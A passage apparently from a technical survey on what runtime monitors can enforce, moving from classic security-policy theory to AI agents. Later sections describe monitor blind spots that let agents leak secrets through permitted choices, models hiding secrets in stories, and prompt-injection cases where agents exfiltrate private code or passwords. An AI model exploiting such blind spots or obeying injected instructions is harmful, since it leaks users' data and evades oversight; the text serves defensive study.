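Limited storage therefore rarely prevents a check from enforcing a rule about combinations. Some rules need unlimited memory, such as one that a number must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, but Schneider saw no reason to expect practical security policies to need much.

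Making sure that the monitor recognises every relevant step is harder. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule has to cover them all. If the finance agent can save a file in a folder that suppliers can open, that is also a way of sending it.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Schneider also asked which rules such monitors can enforce. He considered monitors that watch a single run of a program and can respond only by halting it. They see each step just before it happens, but not future steps or other runs. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that satisfy three conditions.

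The first condition is that the rule judges each run separately. A rule that forbids a program's output from depending on a secret fails this condition, because checking it requires knowing what the program would have output in other runs.

Second, a violation must be one that no later step can repair. Suppose a company requires a log entry for every payment, and its software writes the entry after paying. Between the two steps the run breaks the rule, and a crash at that point could leave the payment unlogged. A monitor that can only halt the program has to stop the payment, even in runs where the entry would have followed.

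Finally, every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. A rule that everyone who asks for the printer must eventually get it fails this test. However long someone has waited, they may still get the printer at the next step, so the monitor can never establish that the program has broken the rule. Adding a maximum waiting time to the rule would solve this.

Together, the conditions mean that if a run breaks the rule, there is some number i such that no run with the same first i steps complies. Many of the rules in earlier sections have this form. Limits on how many records a user may see, limits on the overlap between queries, and caps on a running total of privacy loss are all safety properties. In each case, one access takes the user over the limit, and nothing later can undo it.

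A monitor that works by halting the program can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The rule is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, but halting the program can't prevent the violation because time keeps passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it reaches the limit.

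The theorem also assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step and that the program can't tamper with the monitor's memory. Complete mediation satisfies the first assumption. For a rule about combinations, this may require the monitor to collect reports from several parts of a system, such as a file server and a message service.

### Monitors that hold steps back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than halt the program. They studied edit automata, which can suppress a program's steps or insert new ones. They required these monitors to be sound, so that everything they let through complies with the rule, and transparent, so that they don't change runs that already comply.

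An edit automaton can enforce the rule about payments. When the program tries to pay, the automaton holds the payment back and lets the program continue as if the payment had gone through. Once the program writes the log entry, the automaton releases both steps. If the program never writes the entry, the payment is never made. Databases use the same technique for transactions, where a group of changes takes effect together or not at all.

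Ligatti and colleagues called the rules that monitors can enforce this way infinite renewal properties. Under such a rule, an infinite run complies exactly when it is in compliance at infinitely many points. The payment rule qualifies because a compliant program keeps returning to a point where the log is up to date and the monitor can release the steps it has held. All safety properties also qualify.

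A rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens doesn't qualify. A program that always opens the next file before closing the previous one obeys this rule, because it eventually closes every file, but once it has opened the first file, it always has at least one open. A monitor that held back the program's steps until all its files were closed would hold them back forever.

The technique also requires the monitor to simulate a step convincingly while holding it back. Ligatti and colleagues describe a program that sends an email, waits for the reply and then misuses it. The monitor can't hold the email back until it sees what the program does with the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. Similarly, a monitor can delay the final message of an AI agent's task, but it usually can't delay a search whose results the agent is waiting for.

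### Steps that a monitor can see but not stop

Schneider's example of the clock involves a step that a monitor can observe but not prevent. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes such steps from those a monitor can prevent. Besides the passing of time, a monitor may have to accept a failed login or an administrator's decision to change someone's role.

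They compared two rules that are both safety properties in Schneider's sense. One forbids logins for three time units after a failed attempt. The monitor can't prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can observe both and refuse logins until enough time has passed. The other rule requires a system to deliver something within three time units of a request. This rule is broken when the clock ticks past the deadline, which the monitor can't prevent.

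Basin and colleagues proved that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three things are true:

- The rule allows a program to do nothing.
- An algorithm can decide whether any finite series of steps is the beginning of a run that complies.
- Whenever a run breaks the rule, the violation is already beyond repair at a step that the monitor could have prevented.

A monitor that can't block every access may have to refuse one that the rule would permit on its own. Suppose an analyst may see either of two reports but not both, and a colleague may email her the second without being asked. If the monitor can't block incoming mail, it has to refuse her the first report from the start, even though the second may never arrive. Memory doesn't help in this case, and the monitor has the same options as a memoryless check.

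An algorithm can always decide whether a rule is enforceable if an automaton with a fixed number of states describes the rule, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the best known methods can take exponential time. Basin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide in every case for rules that need a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack of unlimited size for storing information. One such rule is that after a failure, a program must undo all its steps in reverse order before continuing.

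### Monitors that forget the order

A full history records every access in order. Fong asked what a monitor could still enforce if it kept only the set of past accesses, without their order or how often each occurred. He called this set a shallow history.

A set of past actions is enough to enforce "no sending after reading", even though the rule is about order. When the program tries to send a message, everything in the set has already happened, so the monitor only has to check whether the set contains a file read.

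A record of a program's past accesses is also enough to enforce a rule that sorts programs by what they do. A browser may use the network, temporary files and the screen. An editor may use the user's files, temporary files and the screen. A command shell may use the screen and start other programs. The monitor allows a new access only if at least one of these types could have made it and all the program's earlier accesses. A program that has used only the screen could still be any of the three. Once it opens a network connection, it can only be a browser, so the monitor denies it access to the user's files. This prevents an untrusted program from reading the user's files and sending them over the network, but still lets one program read the files and another use the network.

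Fong proved that some rules need more than a shallow history, which records the set of past accesses but not their order. Suppose a rule permits four accesses only in the order a, b, c, d or the order b, a, d, c. After the first two accesses, the monitor must allow only c in the first case and only d in the second, but the recorded set contains a and b in both. If it allows both c and d, it also permits the forbidden order a, b, d, c.

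A monitor can also remember many details but not the ones a rule depends on. Java and similar systems have used stack inspection, which decides what a piece of code may do by looking at the procedures that are still running. When a procedure finishes, its record is removed from the stack. Fong showed that stack inspection can't enforce a rule that procedure b must never run after procedure a, because a may have finished before b starts. Abadi and Fournet, in *Access Control based on Execution History*, called such mechanisms "inherently partial" and proposed that a program's rights should depend on its execution history instead.

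### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms used a history-based rule before computer scientists analysed it. This rule bars an analyst who has seen one company's confidential plans from advising its competitors. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), put it in a form that a computer could enforce. They noted that the London Stock Exchange's version had the force of law and that following it gave firms a defence against certain criminal charges.

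The system groups its files by company and puts competing companies into the same conflict-of-interest class. Each analyst may open the files of at most one company in each class. In Brewer and Nash's example, the firm advises Bank A, Oil Company A and Oil Company B. The two oil companies are in one class, and the bank is in another.

To apply the rule, the system keeps a grid with a row for each analyst and a column for each file. It records which files each analyst has already opened, unlike Anderson's grid, which shows what each user may do. Every cell starts as "false", so a new analyst may open any file. The table traces one analyst's requests.

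| Request | Decision | Companies whose files the analyst has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Company A | Allow | Oil Company A |
| Bank A | Allow | Oil Company A, Bank A |
| Oil Company B | Refuse | Oil Company A, Bank A |

If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, the system would have refused Oil Company A instead. The analyst may open any file at first, so fixed labels on the files couldn't express the rule. The system needs to remember only whether the analyst has seen Bank A, and whether they have seen Oil Company A, Oil Company B or neither, which makes six possible states.

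The firm also needs enough analysts. Each analyst can see only one company in a class, so a firm that advises five car makers needs at least five. Brewer and Nash proved that the minimum is the number of companies in the largest class. That minimum is enough only if someone coordinates the analysts' choices. If five analysts each take a different car maker but all choose to look at Oil Company A, nobody can open Oil Company B's files.

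Analysts often need to compare a company with its industry, so Brewer and Nash let everyone read information that has been sanitised to disguise the companies it came from. They assumed that a firm could disguise it well enough, and did not address the inference problem. Disguising it would be difficult in their own example. If an industry total covers only the two oil companies, an analyst who has seen Oil Company A's figures can subtract them from the total to find Oil Company B's.

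### Passing data between analysts

The rule about opening files doesn't stop two analysts from defeating the wall together. Suppose one has access to Oil Company A and Bank A, and the other has access to Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's plans into one of Bank A's files, the second can read them there, even though neither analyst has opened the files of two competitors.

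Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that an analyst may write to a company's files only if they are allowed to read them and can't read undisguised information about any other company. The first analyst can read Oil Company A's files, so the system won't let them write to Bank A's. Because the rule forbids every write that might pass information from one company's files to another's, the system needs to check only the first analyst's row of the grid. It doesn't have to compare the two histories or check who else might read the bank's files.

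That rule forbids almost all writing. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, pointed out that a consultant who has read two clients' files can no longer write anything, including a report on either client. Sandhu considered this unacceptable for any system that does more than store documents.

Sandhu traced the problem to a failure to distinguish people from the programs they run. A dishonest analyst can pass on secrets by telephone, and no computer system can prevent that. The realistic threat is a malicious program that an honest analyst runs without knowing what it does. He therefore applied the limit on writing to programs. An analyst who advises Bank A and Oil Company A chooses one when she logs in. The programs she runs in a Bank A session can read and write the bank's files but can't read the oil company's. She can log in again later to work on the oil company.

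### Can fixed labels do the same job?

Brewer and Nash also claimed that the Bell-LaPadula model, the standard model of military secrecy, can't express the Chinese Wall. That model puts the usual limit on what users may read, and also lets them write only to files whose labels are at or above their own.

They tried to translate the wall into such labels. With three classes of three companies each, there are 27 ways to choose one company from each class, and an administrator could assign one of these combinations to each analyst in advance. But the analysts then couldn't choose for themselves. And if an analyst falls ill and a colleague takes over a client, the labels don't show whether the colleague has already opened a competitor's files. The administrator could instead give everyone access to everything, but that would remove the wall.

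Sandhu replied that the model can express the policy if a user's label can change. A label in his system lists one company, or none, for each class. New analysts start with an empty label, and the system adds a company when they first read its files. Combining labels that name different companies in the same class yields a special top label, which no user or program may hold, so the system refuses any request that would raise an analyst to that label.

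Sandhu was right that labels are enough to express the Chinese Wall. But a label that changes whenever an analyst reads about a new company records what they have read, so his system also checks history. It stores that history in the label instead of a separate grid. Brewer and Nash ruled out a system whose labels don't change in response to what analysts read, and their objection to that system still holds.

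### Predicting where permitted commands will lead

So far, the permissions have stayed the same. In most systems, users can change them, for example by creating files and sharing them. A series of permitted changes might give someone a right they were never meant to have. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* whether one can predict this.

They represented a system as a grid of rights and a fixed list of commands. Each command may first check that the grid contains certain rights. It then performs a series of basic operations, which can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a user or file. In their example, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and gives Joe the right to run Code and read Data.

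| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | run | read |

Before sharing Data, Sam might want to know whether Joe could give someone else the right to read it. Joe can't, because only the owner of a file can share it in this system. But in systems with more complicated commands, one user's right may allow a second user to obtain a new right, which then makes another command possible. The safety problem, as Harrison and colleagues called it, is whether any series of commands, however long, can add a particular right to a cell that didn't contain it. It isn't about safety properties in Schneider's sense.

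They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system. Their proof uses the grid to imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

- Each square of the tape becomes a user, who owns the user representing the next square. The chain of ownership keeps the squares in order.
- The symbol in a square becomes a right that this user has over itself.
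- One user has an additional right over itself, which shows the machine's position on the tape and its current state.
- Each of the machine's instructions becomes a command that checks for the relevant rights, deletes them and adds new ones. If the machine needs more tape, the command creates another user.

The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the grid only if the machine reaches that state. Alan Turing's work on computability implies that no algorithm can always predict whether a machine will reach its final state, and therefore that none can always predict whether a right will appear. Harrison and colleagues added that even for a single, suitably chosen list of commands, no algorithm can give the correct answer for every starting grid.

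An algorithm can always answer the question in some more restricted systems. In one kind, every command performs only one basic operation, but Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic. Even creating a file and making someone its owner takes two operations. In another kind, commands can't create users or files, so there are only finitely many possible grids, and an algorithm could in principle check them all. But this version of the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the search may take far too long.

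Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof for systems with single-operation commands. The original argument ignored commands that delete rights because they can't help anyone gain one. But under the formal definition, deleting a right from a cell and then adding it back counts as a leak, and that leak can't happen without the deletion. They corrected the proof, and the result still holds. They also found that the general problem is undecidable under several other definitions of a leak.

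The general result doesn't prevent anyone from analysing a particular system. In an example from Tripunitara and Li, Alice owns a file and nobody has the right to read it. The only command that grants this right requires the person using it to have the right already, so nobody can ever get it. The system does leak the right of ownership, but harmlessly, since Alice becomes the owner of any file she creates.

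The result also doesn't stop a monitor from enforcing a rule that Joe must never be able to read the payroll file. That rule is a safety property, and the monitor can refuse any command that would give him the right. It needs only the current grid and the next command to do this. But no general method can determine, before an administrator grants some other right, whether that grant could be the first step towards the forbidden one. If the system relies on the monitor alone, she may find out only when it refuses a command that someone needs for their work.

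## Which rules cannot be enforced by watching one run at a time?

A monitor that watches one run at a time can't enforce the rule that a program's output must not depend on a secret, even if it remembers everything in that run. Schneider gives this as an example of a rule about several runs. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) worked out what this means for AI agents in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, using a meeting-scheduling assistant as an example.

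Suppose Dodd has such an assistant. It can read her whole calendar and may tell colleagues when she is free or busy, but not why. One morning she has an entry at 9 and is free at 10 and 11. Baker asks for a meeting, and the assistant offers 11. The message contains only a free time, so a monitor watching the run finds nothing wrong. But suppose the assistant offers 10 when the 9 o'clock entry is an ordinary meeting, and 11 when it is a confidential job interview, because an interview might overrun. If Baker knows this, he can infer from the offer of 11 that Dodd has an interview.

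### Rules about sets of runs

The table compares this assistant, C, with two others that always offer the same time.

| Assistant | Entry at 9 is a meeting | Entry at 9 is an interview | Does the offer reveal the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Offers 10 | Offers 10 | No |
| B | Offers 11 | Offers 11 | No |
| C | Offers 10 | Offers 11 | Yes |

A rule that sorts individual runs into permitted and forbidden ones has to permit every run of A and B, because those assistants reveal nothing. C offers 10 when the entry at 9 is a meeting, as A does, and 11 when it is an interview, as B does, so the rule has to permit both of C's runs too. Only someone who sees both runs can tell that C leaks.

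The classic rule of this kind is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that the actions of high-clearance users have no effect on what low-clearance users see. Checking a run requires comparing what the low-clearance users saw with what they would have seen in a different run, where the high-clearance users did nothing.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a general theory of such rules. It treats a system as the set of all runs the system could produce. A hyperproperty is a rule that permits some of these sets and forbids others, so mathematically it is a set of sets of runs. Any rule about single runs can be restated as a hyperproperty that permits exactly the systems whose runs all comply, but the example of the three assistants shows that some hyperproperties can't be restated as rules about single runs. *Logics and Algorithms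 for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) describes HyperLTL, a logic that can state many hyperproperties precisely, using phrases such as "for all runs" and "for some run".

Clarkson and Schneider defined a k-safety hyperproperty as one where at most k finite runs can demonstrate any violation, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Schneider's safety properties are the case k = 1. For a program without randomness, noninterference is 2-safety, because two runs that differ only in the secret and produce different public outputs are enough to refute it.

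Another of their examples resembles the aggregation problem. A system splits a secret into k shares, and nobody can reconstruct the secret without all of them. The rule forbids the system from giving out all k shares, even over many runs. If there are three shares and each run outputs one, a monitor that starts afresh every time can't enforce the rule, but a monitor that keeps its record between runs can block the last share.

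Keeping records doesn't solve Dodd's problem so easily, because the second run in the counterexample usually doesn't happen. On the day of the interview, the assistant doesn't also handle an otherwise identical calendar with an ordinary meeting at 9. A monitor has to create that run itself or wait for a day that happens to match.

### The purpose rule

Strict noninterference would make Dodd's assistant useless, because its offers couldn't depend on her calendar at all. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, raised the same objection about an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests. Pandey and colleagues therefore used a weaker rule, which lets the free and busy times affect the output. For every two runs t and t′,

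if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

- low(t) is the declared purpose and any other input that isn't sensitive, such as Baker's request.
- hi(t) is the sensitive information the agent can read, which here is Dodd's full calendar.
- D keeps only the part of that information that the purpose authorises the agent to use. Here it keeps whether each slot is free and drops the reasons.
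- obs(t) is what the agent discloses, and α (alpha) keeps the parts of it that matter to the policy. These are the slots offered, any reason given, the level of detail and the recipient.

If two runs have the same request and the same free and busy times, the assistant must make the same offer in both. Assistant C breaks this rule because its offer also depends on the reason for the entry at 9.

Pandey and colleagues proved that a monitor which watches one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this rule. Any run has the same inputs and the same disclosure as itself, so it satisfies the rule when taken alone. Flagging it would be a false alarm, so the monitor can't flag any run.

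The proof is short because it follows almost directly from the definition. A monitor can't tell whether the assistant offered 11 because of the interview, since it would see exactly the same run if Dodd had assistant B. Pandey and colleagues made this explicit in a second theorem, about agents that behave randomly. Whatever request, free and busy times, and offer the monitor sees, some safe agent and some leaking agent could both have produced them, so the monitor is wrong about one of the two whether or not it raises an alarm.

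If an agent acts randomly, the rule has to concern probabilities. The chance of each offer must be the same whatever the reason for the entry at 9. An assistant that tosses a coin to choose between 10 and 11 meets this requirement and reveals nothing, although two of its runs may differ.

A monitor might do better by reading the agent's written reasoning, if the agent writes that it chose 11 because of the interview. An alarm would still be false under the formal definition, but most people would call it a detection. This evidence is reliable only if the agent reports its reasons accurately. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does not rely on agents' explanations, because a model that is following an attacker's instructions can invent a justification.

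### What a monitor can find in one run

Pandey and colleagues distinguished eight ways permitted actions can break a wider policy. The table lists what a monitor needs to see to detect each one.

| Failure | What the monitor needs to see |
|---|---|
| The agent acts outside the user's task | What the user asked for |
| The agent uses labelled data for the wrong purpose | Labels on the data and the declared purpose |
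| The output comes from a forbidden source | The origin of each piece of data |
| A single disclosure goes beyond the user's consent | What the user has agreed to |
| The agent uses delegated authority without rechecking it | Who delegated the authority, and when anyone last checked it |
| Several disclosures together go beyond the user's consent | A running total of disclosures |
| Labelled data reaches a forbidden output | How data moves between parts of the system |
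| A disclosure depends on an unauthorised fact | More than one run |

A monitor that watches one run at a time can detect everything except the last. It may raise some false alarms when it tracks labelled data, because a label can spread to harmless outputs.

They then compared six published defences. Asking a person to approve each tool call covers none of the eight failures, because they assumed the person sees only the current action. Task Shield, which compares each action with the user's task, covers one. RTBAS and CaMeL both track data through the agent's work; RTBAS covers three failures and CaMeL covers five. FIDES and SAFEFLOW, which attach more detailed labels, cover seven.

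All six miss the leak from Dodd's assistant. The offer of 11 comes from the free and busy times, which the assistant may share, so no forbidden data reaches the message. The interview only influenced the choice between two permitted answers. A monitor could treat every choice made after reading the reasons as tainted, but it would then block nearly all the assistant's messages.

### Tests on judges and agents

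Pandey and colleagues wrote a program called AL-SYNTH to produce test cases by searching for the shortest series of permitted actions that causes each failure. For the scheduling rule, it models two copies of the assistant side by side and looks for matching inputs that produce different offers. This works because every k-safety rule about k runs of a system can be turned into an ordinary safety property of k copies treated as one larger system, as Clarkson and Schneider proved.

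The shortest violation is a pair of three-step runs in which the assistant reads the calendar, works out the free times and proposes one. Pandey and colleagues reproduced it in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. The guard allowed all three steps in both runs, although the assistant proposed slot 10 in one and slot 11 in the other.

They also asked nine language models to judge the steps one at a time. Each model judged ten versions of the scenario three times, for a total of 30 trials. Eight models never blocked a step. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in 3 of its 30 trials, but it also did so in one trial of a harmless control, so it was probably just being cautious. All nine models blocked an obvious violation, an attempt to forward data to an outsider, in every trial, so they weren't simply permissive.

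When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the pair in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. Nothing in a single step could have revealed the leak, so the step-by-step results illustrate the theorem but don't test it. The results for pairs are more informative, but Pandey and colleagues reported no matching test on pairs that complied with the rule, so the perfect scores could also have come from models that flag every pair.

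Another experiment tested a failure that a monitor watching one run at a time can catch. Qwen3-30B, an open model, worked as an agent on a calendar task where the user had agreed to only a limited total amount of disclosure. Each action was permitted, but together the agent's disclosures could exceed the limit. The table shows how often this happened with different guards.

| Guard | Runs with too much disclosure |
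|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Compares each action with the declared purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Keeps a running total of disclosures | 0 of 60 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be due to chance. The running total prevented every failure without blocking any of 120 harmless control runs. A history-based check solved this further case of the aggregation problem because someone had specified a limit and the guard could count towards it. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

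Pandey and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scheduling agent. They kept the free and busy times fixed, changed only the hidden reason, and checked that the agent was offering times instead of refusing. They found no leak in 80 trials and calculated, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate was at most 3.7 per cent.

The first analysis reported a statistically significant leak. The researchers then read the raw output and found that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions, and that their software had picked up a difference in wording. They removed the result because the policy concerns only the slots offered.

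### Leaks in freer writing

The clean result for Sonnet 4.6 may be partly due to the task, because a scheduling assistant has few choices to make. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal or hint at it, and asked them to write a short story. A second copy of the model then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to match one of the words to its story. It was right 70.5 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.6 and 78.1 per cent for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The secret word never appeared in a story, but when it was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

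Telling the models to avoid anything associated with the secret word didn't remove the leak. Sonnet then wrote so far from the subject that the reader was right only 26 per cent of the time, which means that reversing the reader's answers would have made them right 74 per cent of the time. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told much the same joke whatever the secret was.

A personal assistant that writes emails and gives advice has more freedom than a scheduling agent. *InferPriv* (2026) had a separate model read an assistant's replies and guess sensitive facts about the user. The model inferred substantially more than the assistant had stated outright. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that ordinary replies carried information about private facts, and that a judge looking for disclosures in the text largely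 missed this information.

These studies suggest that the problem is real, but they don't measure how often a working scheduling assistant would leak. Pandey and colleagues used synthetic tasks and named tests on realistic work with many tools as the next step. *CalBench* (2026) is closer to a real office. Several agents arrange meetings using private calendars, and the benchmark scores privacy by what others can infer.

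### How much the theorem settles

Pandey and colleagues assessed the six defences from their published designs, without running them. A real version might have bugs that make it catch less than intended. But this hardly affects the main claim, because even a bug-free version couldn't detect a violation of the purpose rule without comparing runs or raising false alarms.

The choice of defences matters more. None of those six compares runs, but other guards do. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (*MELON*, 2025) and He and colleagues had already built guards that rerun an agent under changed conditions. These guards enforce a different rule, so they don't contradict the theorem, but they show that comparing runs during operation is practical.

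Specifying the purpose, which means choosing D and α, is a harder problem. The theorem holds for any choice, but a poor choice makes a comparison useless. If Dodd's department holds interviews only at 9 on Fridays, a busy slot at that time reveals the reason by itself. The rule permits this because D includes the busy times, so the rule doesn't prevent inferences from information the assistant may share.

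Choosing α can be just as difficult. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves the exact text of a reply, and the approval covers one message. A malicious email tells the agent to send a stored secret first. If the secret differs from the reply, the monitor blocks the early message, and the agent sends the reply at the planned time. If they are identical, the monitor allows the early message and blocks the planned one. The attacker receives the same text either way, but one step earlier if the secret matches the reply. The timing reveals whether they match, so the agent leaks information only if α includes timing.

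Dongol proposed a rule that doesn't require a list of what each task may release. It compares the agent with an imaginary version that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in outside text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn no more from it than from the imaginary version. Dongol applied the rule to 25 small example agents, with computer-checked proofs. But the rule addresses only leaks caused by malicious instructions. Assistant C would pass, because its offers of 11 after an interview aren't caused by instructions in outside text.

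### Accepting false alarms

A single-run monitor can enforce the purpose rule by enforcing a stricter one. For example, the university could require the assistant always to offer the earliest free time. The monitor could work out that time from the free and busy times and block any other offer, so the reason for the entry at 9 could not affect the offer. But it would also block assistant B, even though B always offers 11 and reveals nothing.

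This works well when one answer is as good as another, but badly when the assistant is useful for its judgement, for example in leaving Dodd time to walk between buildings. The more of that judgement the rule removes, the less reason there is to use an AI agent.

Dongol proved that a similar restriction protects agents that read untrusted text. Once the agent reads such text, the monitor withdraws every tool that an instruction in the text could trigger, and never restores them. The proof assumes that each malicious instruction triggers only one tool call, and that when the model obeys is fixed in advance. The monitor watches only one run, yet it enforces a rule about pairs of runs. As a result of the restriction, an agent that has just read an email may be unable to answer it.

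### Auditing before use

An organisation can also test an assistant offline by creating pairs of calendars that differ only in the reasons, running the assistant on both, and comparing the offers. Pandey and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 this way.

Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so a single pair of runs proves little. Suppose an assistant offers 11 o'clock 50 per cent of the time when the entry at 9 is an ordinary meeting and 60 per cent of the time when it is an interview. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, an auditor needs nearly 400 runs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the figures are 50 and 51 per cent, the auditor needs about 39,000 of each. No fixed number of runs is enough for every agent, because the difference could always be smaller.

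Runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to the secret. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) tested seven agents on 400 simulated attacks, then repeated the tests with a different random seed, which changed only the order in which the software listed the agents' tools. For one agent, this reversed up to 17 per cent of the results. They also gave seven judge models the same evidence in a different order, and six changed their decisions on 17 to 91 per cent of the proposed actions. An auditor should therefore keep such details fixed and first measure how often two runs with the same calendar differ.

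Even a careful audit covers only the model and situations tested. If the university replaces the model, it has to repeat the audit.

### Comparing runs during operation

A guard can instead create the second run while the agent is working. Zhu et al. and He et al. did this to stop agents from obeying instructions hidden in web pages and emails. Their rule keeps untrusted text from controlling what the agent does, whereas Dodd's keeps secrets from influencing what goes out.

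MELON reruns the agent with the user's task replaced by a neutral one. If the agent still makes a similar tool call, the call probably came from the outside text, so MELON raises an alarm. AttriGuard instead keeps the user's task and weakens any instructions in the outside text. If the agent no longer makes the call, AttriGuard blocks the call.

In tests, AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the agents completed about 3 per cent less of their normal work and used about twice as many tokens, the units of text that models process. When attackers could repeatedly adjust their text to get past the guard, they succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time against an agent using Gemini 2.5. Comparing runs gives the guard information that a single run lacks, but the guard still has to determine whether two tool calls are similar enough to count as the same.

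For Dodd's assistant, a guard could remove the reasons from the calendar, run the assistant again and compare the two offers before sending anything. But withholding the offer whenever the offers differ would leak information the same way a database auditor's refusals do. If Baker gets no answer only when Dodd has an interview, he can infer the interview from the silence. The guard can avoid this by always sending the offer from the run without the reasons, which makes the comparison unnecessary.

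### Secure multi-execution

In 2010, Devriese and Piessens turned this idea into a general method in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*. The system runs a program once for each security level. Each run can read only inputs at or below its own level and gets a default value in place of the others. The system releases each output only from the run at that output's level.

With two levels, a low run of Dodd's assistant receives Baker's request and the free and busy times, and writes the message to Baker. A high run receives the whole calendar and writes the text that only Dodd will read, such as a reminder to prepare for the interview. The message to Baker can't depend on the interview because the run that wrote it never had access to the reasons for the busy times.

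The method also stops programs from leaking information about a secret without copying it. In Devriese and Piessens's example, a script on an email website checks whether a message contains "abc" and adds a 1 or a 0 to the address of an image it requests. The owner of the website hosting the image can read the digit and learn whether the message contains "abc". Under secure multi-execution, the run that requests the image can't read the email, so the digit reveals nothing about the message.

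Devriese and Piessens proved that secure multi-execution enforces noninterference for every program in their simple model language, and that it doesn't change the results of a program that already complies, provided the program finishes. It can offer both guarantees, which no single-run monitor can, because it controls which inputs each run receives instead of detecting leaks afterwards.

Running a program once for each security level takes extra computation. In tests on JavaScript programs with two security levels, running the levels one after the other at least doubled the running time of most programs. Running them at the same time on a two-core computer added 2 to 25 per cent to the running time but needed 50 to 100 per cent more memory. One program that spent much of its time waiting for input and output ran faster than normal, because the two runs could wait at the same time.

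The original method doesn't let a secret affect public output at all, but most useful agents need some exceptions. In *Secure Multi-Execution*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld adapted the method to permit deliberate releases. For Dodd's assistant, the release is the list of free and busy times, which the system extracts from the calendar before the low run starts.

With a language model, the two runs may also produce different results by chance. The low run might offer Baker 10 o'clock while the high run puts him in Dodd's diary for 11. The system can prevent this by giving the high run a copy of the message Baker received, since information is allowed to flow from the low run to the high one.

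Dodd could still lose the extra hour that Assistant C allowed by offering 11 in case the interview overran, because a run without information about the interview may offer 10. She can block out that hour herself, but Baker will then see that she is busy until 11.

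## Does tracking data flow stop leaks built from permitted tool calls?

In the finance office example, an agent read the payroll file and then sent several salaries to a supplier. The salaries moved from the file to the message within a single run, so detecting the leak doesn't require comparing runs. A monitor that can follow the data could block this message and still let the agent send the supplier an invoice number.

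An agent may leak data by mistake, or an outsider may cause the leak. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Language models can't reliably tell these instructions from the user's, so the agent may carry them out with the user's permissions.

### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against giving an agent three capabilities at once: access to private data, exposure to text that a stranger may have written, and a way to send information out. Each capability is useful alone, and an ordinary email assistant has all three, since it searches the user's mailbox, reads incoming messages and writes replies.

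One of Willison's examples is a flaw reported in 2025 in the official connector between AI agents and GitHub, a website where programmers keep both public and private code. The leak takes three steps:

- The agent reads an issue, a comment on a public project, which an attacker has written.
- It reads information in the user's private projects.
- It opens a pull request, a proposed change to a project, which exposes the private information to the attacker.

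The connector offered all three operations, and a programmer might want an agent to perform any of them. In *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (2025), Willison described a similar demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. An agent read a web page disguised as a technical guide, collected passwords and code from the user's files, and sent them out by visiting the attacker's website.

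Willison listed more than a dozen such flaws in commercial products since 2023. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route data could take out. But no vendor can do this for users who combine tools from several suppliers, and almost any web request can carry data, even one that loads an image.

Models have become better at ignoring injected instructions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that its model GPT-5.6 Sol failed about a sixth as often as a model OpenAI had been using four months earlier. But every model still failed sometimes in a contest cited by *Bounded Agents* (2026), which included 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Their failure rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 500 of them against a model that fails 0.5 per cent of the time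 has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Withholding one of the three

The simplest defence is never to give an agent all three capabilities. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of them within one session unless a person supervises it. Meta's definition of the third capability is broader than Willison's and includes changing anything as well as communicating with outsiders.

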